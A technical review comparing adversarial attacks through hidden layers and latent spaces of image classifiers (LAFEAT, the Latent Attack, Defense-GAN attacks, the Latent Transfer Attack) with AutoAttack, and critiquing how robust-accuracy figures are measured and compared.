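The 2021 *LAFEAT* paper does not mention treating the margin as a constant in its formula or pseudocode. Yu and Xu, who use nearly the same division, specify that the divisor carries no gradient, and Yu and colleagues name the PyTorch operation for this, `detach()`, in their 2025 study. Yunrui Yu is the first author of all three papers, so LAFEAT's experiments probably treated the margin as a constant too. Anyone who implements the attack from the 2021 paper alone has to add this step.

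### Choosing the layer and the weight

In principle, an attacker would choose the hidden classifiers, their weights, the step sizes and the loss together to do the most damage. That search is far too large, so Yu, Gao and Xu paired each hidden layer in turn with the output, at equal weights, and kept the layer that worked best over all the test pictures. On most defences this was the second-to-last residual block (a group of layers with a skip connection around it), so an evaluator can usually use that block without testing the others. On one defence from 2019, the sixth block from the end worked best.

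LAFEAT thus works best near the end of the network and the Latent Attack near the beginning, probably because they use the features differently. LAFEAT needs features that let a very simple classifier tell the classes apart, and those appear late. The Latent Attack has to reproduce particular features by changing the picture, which is easier when there are few layers between the picture and those features.

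The best mixing weight, $\beta$, varied from one defence to another, so LAFEAT tries several. It starts at 0.5 and tries the other values only on pictures the model still classifies correctly. The longer grid runs from 0 to 0.9, where 0 means an attack on the output alone. The paper's main formula applies $\beta$ to the hidden layer, as here, but its pseudocode applies it to the output, so 0.9 in one is 0.1 in the other.

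Choosing the weight separately for each picture is as fair to the defence as AutoAttack's scoring by the worst result, but it takes more computation. The multi-targeted version of LAFEAT runs the untargeted attack and then targets each wrong class in turn, which makes ten attacks on CIFAR-10. With six weights and 100 iterations per run, a picture that the model still classifies correctly after every attack takes 100 × 6 × 10 = 6,000 iterations.

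Yu, Gao and Xu count only forward passes, and put the worst case at 6,000 for LAFEAT and 8,300 for AutoAttack. But each LAFEAT iteration also needs a backward pass. If both kinds of pass are counted, LAFEAT takes about 12,000 on a picture that survives the attack, while AutoAttack takes 9,727. LAFEAT can therefore save computation only on pictures that it gets the model to misclassify early.

### How the attacks compare

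| | APGD | AutoAttack | Latent Attack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable changed | The picture | The picture | The hidden features, then the picture | The picture |
| Objective | A loss on the output logits | Cross-entropy, targeted DLR, distance to the decision boundary (FAB) and margin (Square Attack) | The loss of the later layers, then the distance to the target features | Cross-entropy on a rescaled mix of output and hidden-layer logits |
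| Permitted set | Pictures within epsilon of the original, with values from 0 to 1 | The same | The same for the picture, plus a separate limit on the target features | The same |
| Preparation | None | None | Choose a layer and measure how far adversarial examples move its features | Train a classifier on a hidden layer, and search for the best layer if necessary |
| Free settings | Loss, iterations, restarts | None in the standard version | Layer, hidden-layer limit, two step sizes, steps per stage, rounds | Layer, mixing weights, iterations, whether to aim at chosen classes |

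The attacks' figures are comparable when the network, test pictures and epsilon are the same, because the permitted set of pictures is the same in every column. The Latent Attack's extra limit does not change this, since it applies only to the target features. Attacks that search an image generator's latent space are different because they may produce pictures far outside the usual limit.

Evaluators may choose different layers or weights when they run LAFEAT on the same network, so they should publish those choices and the number of iterations with their results.

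LAFEAT works only under L-infinity limits. *LAFIT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2024) extends the method to other Lp limits, including L2. It still uses hidden features in its gradient steps, but its new loss normalizes the logits to keep floating-point errors from masking the gradient.

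## Do attacks through hidden layers find weaknesses that AutoAttack misses?

In the main comparison by Yu, Gao and Xu, LAFEAT reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack on all 24 networks, so it finds adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. But the difference was less than 0.2 percentage points on two thirds of the networks, and LAFEAT differs from AutoAttack in several ways besides its use of hidden layers. The older Latent Attack hardly did better than PGD.

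### The Latent Attack against PGD

Kumari and colleagues tested the Latent Attack on adversarially trained networks, limiting perturbations to 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for the CIFAR photographs.

| Test set | PGD steps | Accuracy left by PGD | Accuracy left by the Latent Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 92.52% | 90.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 23.01% | 22.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 47.41% | 47.46% |

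The PGD runs on CIFAR used few steps. When Kumari and colleagues ran PGD on versions of these networks with slightly more adversarial training, going from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Adding steps therefore strengthened the attack more than using hidden layers did. The Latent Attack's figures are also for the layer that worked best on each dataset.

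The 1.7-point gap on MNIST is more interesting, but an attack on the output alone might have closed it. Croce and Hein ran APGD and Square Attack on a digit network of the same design, trained by Mądry and colleagues, and each attack reduced accuracy to below 90.78%. That network had different weights, so this is only tentative evidence that PGD was weak here.

Kumari and colleagues had more success with a defence, latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes an adversarially trained network on both altered pictures and altered features fed straight into the later layers. After two epochs of this on CIFAR-10, the network had 53.04% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. Two more epochs of ordinary adversarial training instead gave 46.19%, and adding random noise to the features gave 46.41%, so the benefit came from attacking the features rather than just disturbing them.

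Croce and Hein later found that AutoAttack reduced the defended network's accuracy to 49.12%. That is still about five points above the network of Mądry and colleagues, so much of the gain was probably real. But AutoAttack, which does not target hidden layers, found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, even after training had made those layers more robust.

### Seven defences, one block at a time

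Yu, Gao and Xu tested seven defences that were reported to be highly robust to PGD. They trained a small classifier on the features from one residual block and ran 100 steps of PGD against that classifier alone. They then gave the altered pictures to the complete network, and repeated the test for other blocks. The pictures often fooled the complete network too, even when it had withstood PGD. They concluded that a loss can be flat with respect to the picture while the hidden features still change sharply.

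That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the hidden layers were needed. Its control was PGD with cross-entropy on the output, which can fail just because the logits are too large. A newly trained hidden classifier may have logits on a scale that avoids this problem. One of the seven was the neural-level-sets network, on which PGD works once the output logits are rescaled. A fairer control would have been PGD on the output with the CW loss or rescaled cross-entropy.

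### LAFEAT against AutoAttack

The main comparison includes all seven defences. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation limit of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES, self-adaptive training and neural level sets), ordered by LAFEAT's lead over AutoAttack. PGD and FAB ran for 100 iterations. LAFEAT also used 100 iterations per run, and its runs covered six mixing weights and every wrong class as a target.

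| Defence | PGD | FAB | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Most forward passes per picture* | *100* | *100* | *8,300* | *6,000* | |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 19.14% | 13.42% | 11.16% | 2.26 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 43.34% | 36.45% | 35.24% | 1.21 |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 27.18% | 1.35% | 0.22% | 1.13 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.93% | 41.87% | 34.22% | 33.39% | 0.83 |
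| Feature scattering | 69.01% | 43.42% | 36.64% | 36.02% | 0.62 |
| Neural level sets | 79.83% | 40.98% | 40.22% | 39.81% | 0.41 |
| MMA training | 47.29% | 46.88% | 40.21% | 39.84% | 0.37 |
| Polytope conformity loss | 19.42% | 5.81% | 0.28% | 0.06% | 0.22 |
| Misclassification-aware training | 62.55% | 57.60% | 56.29% | 56.13% | 0.16 |
| Self-adaptive training | 56.58% | 54.52% | 53.33% | 53.19% | 0.14 |
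| HYDRA | 59.98% | 58.33% | 57.14% | 57.02% | 0.12 |
| Pre-training | 57.54% | 55.58% | 54.92% | 54.80% | 0.12 |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.44% | 44.52% | 43.41% | 43.29% | 0.12 |
| Extra unlabelled pictures | 62.17% | 60.85% | 59.53% | 59.42% | 0.11 |
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.96% | 53.08% | 52.98% | 0.10 |
| Robustness library | 52.32% | 50.67% | 49.21% | 49.11% | 0.10 |
| YOPO | 46.15% | 45.80% | 44.83% | 44.73% | 0.10 |
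| Adversarial training with early stopping | 57.24% | 54.30% | 53.42% | 53.34% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.26% | 60.72% | 60.04% | 59.97% | 0.07 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 62.17% | 54.47% | 53.74% | 53.68% | 0.06 |

On four CIFAR-100 networks, the gaps were between 0.07 and 0.17 points. The pass counts leave out backward passes; including them would put LAFEAT's worst case above AutoAttack's.

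The seven defences from the block-by-block experiment are all in the top eight rows, so LAFEAT's lead is largest where PGD was most misleading. But AutoAttack had already broken these defences without using hidden features, and on each one it accounts for at least 96% of the drop from PGD's figure to LAFEAT's. FAB alone, which also uses only the output, accounts for most of that drop.

On the stylized defence, LAFEAT fooled the network on at least 226 of the test pictures that survived AutoAttack, or about a sixth of them. Each is a genuine adversarial example, regardless of why LAFEAT found it.

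The gaps of about a tenth of a point are harder to attribute to attacking hidden layers, because other kinds of extra search bring similar gains. MultiTargeted, which attacks only the output, did so on RobustBench. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used an automatically assembled ensemble to lower measured robust accuracy by 0.03 to 0.07 points on three leading networks from 2021. On the public leaderboard for attacks on TRADES, LAFEAT only tied with the best existing entry.

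Yu, Gao and Xu also ran a longer version of LAFEAT with 1,000 iterations and ten mixing weights, or up to 100,000 forward passes per image. It lowered accuracy by at most another 0.10 points. The shorter version had therefore found nearly all the weaknesses that this kind of search could find, though a different kind might find more.

One entry in their table overstates how much LAFEAT lowers the accuracy of the neural-level-sets network. It lists the network's reported accuracy as 79.67% and LAFEAT's reduction as almost 40 points. But 79.67% is the accuracy after a single run of APGD with cross-entropy. The reduction is about 3.4 points when measured from the accuracy given in the original paper.

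### How much is due to the hidden features?

LAFEAT combines hidden features with a rescaled loss, a steadily shrinking step size, and attacks aimed at each wrong class. In the cleanest attempt to isolate the effect of the hidden features, Yu, Gao and Xu ran an untargeted version of LAFEAT with and without them on two WideResNet-32-10 networks. One network had ordinary adversarial training, and the other also had adversarial training on its hidden layers.

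| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | LAFEAT without hidden features | LAFEAT with hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.56% | 47.06% | 41.21% | 41.05% |
| Hidden layers trained too | 83.53% | 47.17% | 41.50% | 41.26% |

On the ordinary network, LAFEAT's figure was 6.01 points lower than PGD's, and 5.85 points of that gap remained without hidden features. The other 0.16 may overstate what hidden features contribute. LAFEAT tries ten mixing weights, which produce ten different attacks when there are hidden logits to mix. Without hidden logits, the ten runs can differ only in their random starting points, so some of the 0.16 may come from the greater variety of attacks. The experiment covers only networks with ordinary, useful gradients, where one would expect hidden features to matter least.

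A broader test used all 16 combinations of the four ingredients against 14 defences, including the seven that had resisted PGD. For each combination, the table shows the number of defences on which accuracy was lower than under AutoAttack.

| Other ingredients | Without hidden features | With hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Rescaled loss | 0 | 4 |
| Shrinking step | 1 | 5 |
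| Multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Rescaled loss, multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Shrinking step, multiple targets | 3 | 7 |
| Rescaled loss, shrinking step | 5 | 8 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

The best evidence for hidden features is that adding them won three to five more defences in every row, a steadier gain than any other ingredient gave. The rescaled loss, for example, won no extra defences unless the attack also used the shrinking step. Yu, Gao and Xu also found that adding hidden features always lowered average accuracy more than adding any other ingredient not yet in use.

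However, the counts don't measure the size of each win. On seven of the 14 defences, even the complete attack beat AutoAttack by only 0.10 to 0.16 points, so a tiny improvement could turn a loss into a win. The ingredient labelled as hidden features also included the search over mixing weights, which gives the attack more attempts. Without any hidden features, the other three ingredients beat AutoAttack on nine defences. A control with the same number of runs, all attacking the output but with varied losses or starting points, would have shown whether the gains came from the hidden features or the extra attempts.

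The same paper reports that using hidden features speeds up the search. On four defences, LAFEAT needed between 4 and 160 iterations to match ten 100-iteration runs of APGD with the DLR loss. However, those runs used the untargeted DLR loss, and AutoAttack uses the targeted version, which is nearly always stronger. The 4-iteration result came from the neural-level-sets network, where the DLR loss does particularly badly but the CW loss does not. Here too, LAFEAT differed from APGD in its loss and step schedule as well as in its use of hidden features.

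Yu, Gao and Xu also compared published PGD figures with LAFEAT's on four networks from the HYDRA project, which differ in how far they were pruned (how many of their weights were set to zero). The gap grew from 3.26 points with no pruning to 4.57 points when 99% of the weights were zero. They suggest that attacks on the whole model can overestimate the robustness of compressed networks. But this comparison left out AutoAttack, which closed 2.84 of the 2.96 points between PGD and LAFEAT on the HYDRA network in the main table. A better attack on the output would probably close most of the gap on the pruned networks as well.

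*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) says LAFEAT takes an unacceptable amount of time and memory because new modules must be trained for each defence. That criticism seems too harsh if the evaluator uses the usual block near the end of the network. Training the modules for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes five million forward passes, while attacking 5,000 surviving test images takes about 60 million. The criticism is stronger when the evaluator must search for the best block, because the attack has to be repeated on each one.

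LAFIT, the 2024 successor, also combines hidden features with a new loss, so lower accuracy under LAFIT could come from either. A test would have to vary them separately to show which.

### An attack on batch-normalized layers

Some attackers have only a network's early layers, for example because a company has published them as a feature extractor. *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (Ghose, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed for this case, which needs neither the network's output nor the correct label.

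It relies on batch normalization, a step that shifts and rescales each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A vector $z$ of $d$ such features has an expected squared length of $d$. If the features are also nearly independent, almost all vectors lie near the surface of a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ centred on zero. The point least similar to $z$ is then $-z$, on the opposite side.

The attack changes the picture so as to turn its features away from their original direction. With $z^0$ as the original features and $z^t$ as those after $t$ steps, it raises

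$$L_{\text{radial}} = -\frac{\langle z^0, z^t\rangle}{\|z^0\|\,\|z^t\|}.$$

The gradient of this loss is zero at the start, because the similarity between a vector and itself is at its maximum. The attack therefore uses its first steps to shorten the feature vector, by increasing $-\|z^t\|$, and switches to changing its angle once the features have moved.

Ghose and colleagues tested the hidden-layer attack on undefended ImageNet networks. The attacker could use about the first three quarters of each network. The table shows accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.03, close to 8/255.

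| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Hidden-layer attack | Same attack, one layer before batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.75% | 1.95% | 0.01% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 8.18% | 0.03% | 14.0% | 17.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 10.23% | 0.04% | 5.0% | 8.2% |

PGD already reduced accuracy to almost zero, so these results can't show whether hidden-layer attacks find weaknesses that output attacks miss. They do show how far an attacker can lower accuracy without the model's output. Fine-tuning the later layers for another task didn't stop the attack either. After Ghose and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to CIFAR-100, the attack through its unchanged layers reduced accuracy to 2.32%, compared with 0.16% for PGD with full access.

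The hidden-layer attack did beat PGD on one measure. At a limit of 0.1, the right class stayed among ResNet-152's five highest-scoring classes for 3.3% of images under PGD, but only 0.8% under the hidden-layer attack. PGD is designed to lower the right class's probability, and can succeed even if that class is still in second place. The hidden-layer attack scrambles the features, which seems to push the right class further down the ranking. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this difference because it counts only the top answer.

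The role of batch normalization is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The attack did no better than random noise on ResNets built without batch normalization, but those networks also used Fixup, a different initialization method. The attack was only three to four points weaker when moved to the layer before batch normalization. It also worked on vision transformers, which use a different kind of normalization.

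### Current models

There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of LAFEAT, LAFIT or a similar attack on the networks that now lead RobustBench. LAFEAT's comparison dates from 2021, and its strongest CIFAR-10 network had about 60% robust accuracy, compared with almost 74% for the current leader. It is not known whether an attack through hidden layers would lower the leader's figure. The older results suggest a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points on an ordinary adversarially trained network, but the effect on a leading network would have to be measured by running the attack.

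Recent improvements have come from variants of APGD rather than from attacks through hidden layers. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity strengthened untargeted APGD by starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR, which made it almost as effective as the targeted version, which takes much more compute. The corrections to the MeanSparse networks on RobustBench came from APGD with BPDA.

### Where a hidden-layer objective can help

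A hidden-layer objective is most promising when the obstacle to an attack lies between the chosen layer and the output. Very large logits are the simplest example, but CW, DLR and FAB also handle those, with less computation. A hidden-layer objective is more useful against a network whose later layers give no useful gradient in any output score, while its earlier features still respond to the image and separate the classes. None of LAFEAT's 24 networks was an extreme example of this, since AutoAttack came within 2.3 points of LAFEAT on all of them.

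Rounding, image compression and the trained front ends of Boytsov and colleagues all act before the first hidden layer, so moving the attack's objective to a hidden layer does not help against them. An attacker still needs BPDA or an attack on the classifier alone. A k-winners-take-all network has jumps in layer after layer, and a hidden-layer objective avoids only those that come after its own layer.

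Randomness before the chosen layer makes the hidden gradient as unreliable as the output gradient, so an attack using either needs EOT. If the random step comes after that layer, the hidden objective gives a consistent direction. But the altered image must still fool the output on most random draws, and the hidden classifier can't measure this because the draws don't affect it. LAFEAT's comparison included no randomized defences, so it doesn't show how well hidden-layer attacks work against them.

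## What else is called a latent-space attack, and what does it measure?

LAFEAT and the Latent Attack use hidden features to decide how to change a picture, but the pictures they produce stay within the ordinary pixel limit. Researchers also call two other kinds of method "latent-space attacks": those that search the short codes of an image generator, and those that overwrite a network's hidden activations without finding a picture that produces them. Results from these other methods can look like robust accuracy but aren't comparable to it. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy under a pixel limit only if it produces an actual picture that is within that limit of a test picture and that the whole defended system gets wrong.

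### Defense-GAN's inner search

A generator $G$ is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the code $z$, into a picture. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generator on clean pictures and put it in front of a classifier. For each picture $x$ it receives, their defence looks for the code that reproduces it best,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2,$$

and classifies $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. They hoped that a generator trained only on clean pictures would be unable to reproduce the attacker's changes.

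The defence runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random codes and keeps the closest match, because no formula gives the best code. On MNIST digits attacked with FGSM at a limit of 0.3, one classifier's accuracy was 21.7% without the defence and 98.8% with it.

To attack the whole system by gradient, an attacker has to calculate how the final code depends on the picture. If the search moves the code by $-\eta\nabla_z\|G(z_t)-x\|_2^2$ at each step, then

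$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} + 2\eta\,J_G(z_t)^\top.$$

Here $H_t$ contains the second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to the code, and $J_G$ contains the rates at which the pixels change with the code. The picture's influence on the first step is multiplied by 199 more factors of the form $I - \eta H_t$. If each factor is 0.9 in some direction, that influence almost disappears, which does little harm because later steps add new terms. But it grows more than a hundred million times in a direction where each factor is 1.1, and outweighs the rest. Choosing the closest of ten matches also adds jumps.

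Samangouei and colleagues listed this difficulty as an advantage of their method. They also reported accuracy under FGSM of 94.7% with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200, and took this to mean that a longer search makes the defence more robust. But a short search also reproduces clean digits badly. Another of their classifiers scored 92.7% on clean digits with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200, so the attack may explain little of the difference in accuracy under FGSM.

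Their own results show a warning sign of gradient masking. One classifier's accuracy was 98.8% under white-box FGSM but 93.1% or 91.4% under black-box FGSM, depending on the substitute model. The perturbation limit and search settings were the same, so the attack was weaker when the attacker knew the defence.

### Searching for a code instead of a picture

Athalye and colleagues avoided the inner search by reparameterization. Suppose a defence computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the inner search, and a differentiable function $h$ produces only images that $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then search over $z$ using gradients of $f(h(z))$, which does not contain $g$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator $G$, because the generated image nearest to $G(z)$ is $G(z)$ itself.

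They started from the code that best matched the original digit and minimized

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier makes a mistake and $c$ sets its weight. This found a misclassified picture for every digit. The average change was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 on the classifier without the defence. These figures are L2 lengths divided by the 784 pixels, so the lengths themselves are about 2.1 and 1.5.

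This attack failed on the real system because of errors in the inner search, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead. BPDA reduced accuracy to 55% at a limit of 0.0051 per pixel.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, closed most of that gap in a 2019 revision of their paper. They looked for a code whose picture stays misclassified when something nudges it slightly:

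$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[L\left(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2},\, y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051.$$

The random vector $\tau$ sets the direction of the nudge, $\sigma$ sets its length, and $L$ is the CW loss. Each step averages over 100 nudges, as in EOT. The nudges simulate the errors of the inner search, so the attacker does not have to differentiate through it. If the search typically returns a picture 0.5 away from the one it received, it may move a picture only 0.1 past the decision boundary back to the correct side. A picture whose neighbors within a distance of 0.5 are all misclassified will usually still be misclassified after the search. To enforce the distance limit, the attack penalizes distance from the original and increases the penalty's weight whenever the picture is too far away.

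When the inner search ran for 20,000 steps, as in Athalye and colleagues' test, this attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, compared with 55% under their attack. With the original 200 steps, accuracy fell to 5%. A short search gives more varied reconstructions, so for that test Jalal and colleagues tried nudges of length 1 to 3.5 on each digit, where 0.5 had been enough before.

Both figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the attack started from the MNIST test digits, kept each change within the limit, and ran the finished pictures through the complete defence. However, the limit is generous. A change of 0.0051 per pixel corresponds to an L2 length of 4.0, enough to change all 784 pixels by 0.14 each. Jalal and colleagues tested their own digit classifiers at lengths of 1.5 and 2.5, and we can't infer from the 3% how Defense-GAN would do at those lengths.

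### A 0% that does not describe the working defence

The same paper describes an "overpowered" attack, which searches for two latent codes whose pictures look alike but that the classifier labels differently. Neither picture has to resemble a test picture. Jalal and colleagues write that this attack reduces a simple defence of the Defense-GAN type to 0% accuracy. Readers could easily mistake that figure for the robust accuracy of the working system.

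Their experiment on photographs of faces contradicts that reading. The classifier, which had to tell men from women, gave different answers for 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit. When the pictures went through the whole defence, no pair produced different answers, which the researchers attributed to errors in the inner search. The 0% can therefore apply only to an idealized defence whose search is perfect. The results table of Athalye and colleagues can be misread in the same way, because a footnote gives Defense-GAN 0% accuracy in principle, beside the 55% measured in practice.

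Pairs of generated images may still be useful for training. Jalal and colleagues alternated ordinary adversarial training with updates on such pairs, then tested the resulting model on real MNIST digits with a 40-step PGD attack.

| Training | Accuracy at L2 length 1.5 | Accuracy at L2 length 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| With pairs of generated pictures | 96.26% | 95.21% |

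These are ordinary measurements under a pixel limit, but the result in the last row should be checked with a stronger attack. The other two networks lose 14 and 22 points when the limit rises, while the new network loses about one. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign of gradient masking, because a much larger limit should make an attack much more successful. The new network may be very robust, but the comparison used only PGD, with 40 or 100 steps.

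Some evaluators drop the pixel limit and measure distance between codes instead. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) did this for five classifiers in each of three image tasks. Robustness to changes in the code correlated with accuracy on clean pictures, but not with ordinary adversarial robustness. A small change to a code can alter the content of a picture, such as the shape of an object, and change many pixels by a large amount. This measure may be informative about natural variation, but it can't replace a test with a pixel limit of 8/255.

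### Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, published a much newer search over codes in March 2026. They use the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Its encoder compresses a picture into a code, and its decoder $D$ turns the code back into a picture. The attack changes the code to minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathrm{CE}\left(f(t(D(z))), y\right)\right] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(|D(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\, 0\right).$$

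The first term raises the cross-entropy loss of a classifier $f$, averaged over random resizing and cropping $t$. The second penalizes pixel changes larger than $\epsilon$, here 16/255. The attacker has access to one network, the surrogate, and uses the finished images against others.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled nine ImageNet networks (including the surrogate) on 89.9% of pictures on average, compared with 83.4% for the best competing attack. The rates were 71.3% and 49.5% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and 63.9% and 35.5% on a diffusion purifier. Shaar and colleagues credit the decoder, which tends to produce smooth, large-scale changes that a purifier has trouble separating from the picture. Smoothness is a plausible cause, but the attack also changed the pictures more than most competing attacks did.

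The penalty makes large changes costly but does not forbid them. The reported image quality shows that the pictures broke the limit. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, and a lower value means a larger change. If no pixel value moves by more than 16/255, PSNR cannot be lower than

$$-10\log_{10}\left((16/255)^2\right) \approx 24.05 \text{ dB}.$$

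The averages for the three surrogates were 22.26, 21.99 and 18.75 dB, so at least some pictures, and probably most, were over the limit. Six of the seven competing attacks averaged between 24.9 and 27.8 dB. The seventh, DiffAttack, also uses a generative model and averaged below 24.05 dB.

Other results in the paper confirm that the penalty does little. Removing it raised the average success rate from 89.9% to 90.3%, and setting $\epsilon$ anywhere from 4/255 to 32/255 kept the rate between 89.5% and 89.9%. If $\epsilon$ were a strict limit, an eightfold increase should make a large difference. In a separate study, eight participants judged 19% of the attack's pictures to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of clean pictures.

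The attack produces real pictures, so it is evidence that these networks and purifiers fail on smooth changes that people can often see. To get a bound on robust accuracy at 16/255, an evaluator could clip each finished picture to that limit and classify it again. Shaar and colleagues avoid clipping during the search because re-encoding a clipped picture would disturb the code, but a single clip at the end requires no re-encoding. It would probably lower the attack's success rate.

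### Changing the activations in transit

Some attacks change a network's internal activations and never produce a picture. In split computing, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. Someone who controls the connection could change the activations on the way. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) compared this with changing the picture, using ten attacks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks classified correctly. The table gives some of the paper's success rates for PGD, so higher figures mean more mistakes.

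| Network and limit | Picture | Activations after block 1 | After block 3 | After block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG-16, 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-152, 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152, 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

Attacks on the activations succeeded less often than attacks on the pictures, especially in deep layers. The researchers conclude that hidden representations are more robust than pictures, and that splitting a network later makes it safer but requires more computation on the phone. They support this with a proof that, for the same loss of information about the right class, changing the activations does less harm than changing the picture.

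The experiments do not meet the proof's condition, because they hold the numerical limit equal rather than the loss of information. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, but activations have no fixed range. If all the activations at the split were multiplied by ten and the server divided them by ten, the network would give the same answers, but a limit of 0.003 on the activations would allow only a tenth of the effective change. The attack's success rate would fall even though the classifier had not improved. The decline with depth may therefore partly reflect differences in scale between layers.

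Kumari and colleagues had scaled the limit to each layer's features and found the reverse, that the later layers were weaker than the whole network. Their networks were adversarially trained, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but the choice of limit alone could determine which part of a network looks weaker.

Success rates for attacks on activations are directly relevant to someone protecting a phone's connection to a server, provided the attack's limit reflects what an intruder could change. They give neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy under a pixel limit. Changed activations may cause a misclassification even if no permitted image produces them, and an attack on one layer may fail even if an adversarial image exists.

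Widening the hidden-layer limit to include every activation that permitted pictures can produce would not solve this. True accuracy under that limit could be no higher than true accuracy under the pixel limit, so a *proof* of robustness there would carry over to pictures. An attack's figure would not carry over, because an attack can miss some errors and overestimate accuracy. If true accuracy were 30% for activations and 50% for pictures, an attack on the activations might report 35% or 60%, so its figure could fall on either side of the 50%.

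### Training on altered activations

Activation changes that no picture can produce may still be useful in training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wanted to protect networks against failures that developers had not found. If $h$ stands for the early layers and $g$ for the later ones, their training objective is

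$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\left(g(h(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\right).$$

Ordinary adversarial training adds the change $\delta_i$ to the picture instead. Casper and colleagues say they are not defending against an attacker who can reach the hidden layers. They accept that some of the altered activations correspond to no real input, and see this as an advantage because training can then address a failure before anyone finds a picture that causes it.

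Their image experiment began with an ImageNet ResNet-50 in which they had planted eight trojans, hidden rules that make the network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears. Four triggers were small patches and four were natural features of photographs. They then trained the network for one epoch on clean pictures, with either random or adversarial changes to the activations just before the final pooling layer, or with adversarial changes to the pictures themselves. They repeated this with different limits on the changes, and at several points in training they tested the networks on clean pictures, on the trojan triggers and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

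Training with adversarial changes to the activations gave all the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. Casper and colleagues summarize each set of trade-offs by the area under its curve. The improvement in area was greater than with ordinary adversarial training by 68% for the unseen attacks, 68% for the patch trojans and 1.5% for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare areas, not robust accuracy. Most networks became more vulnerable to the unseen attacks after ordinary adversarial training.

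The tests left out FGSM and PGD because ordinary adversarial training had used similar attacks. This is a fair way to test protection against unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy under a standard pixel limit. The limit on activation changes during training doesn't provide that measure either, since Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of such a change is hard to interpret and that results depend on the choice of layer. Measuring these networks' robustness at, say, 4/255 would require attacking the images directly.
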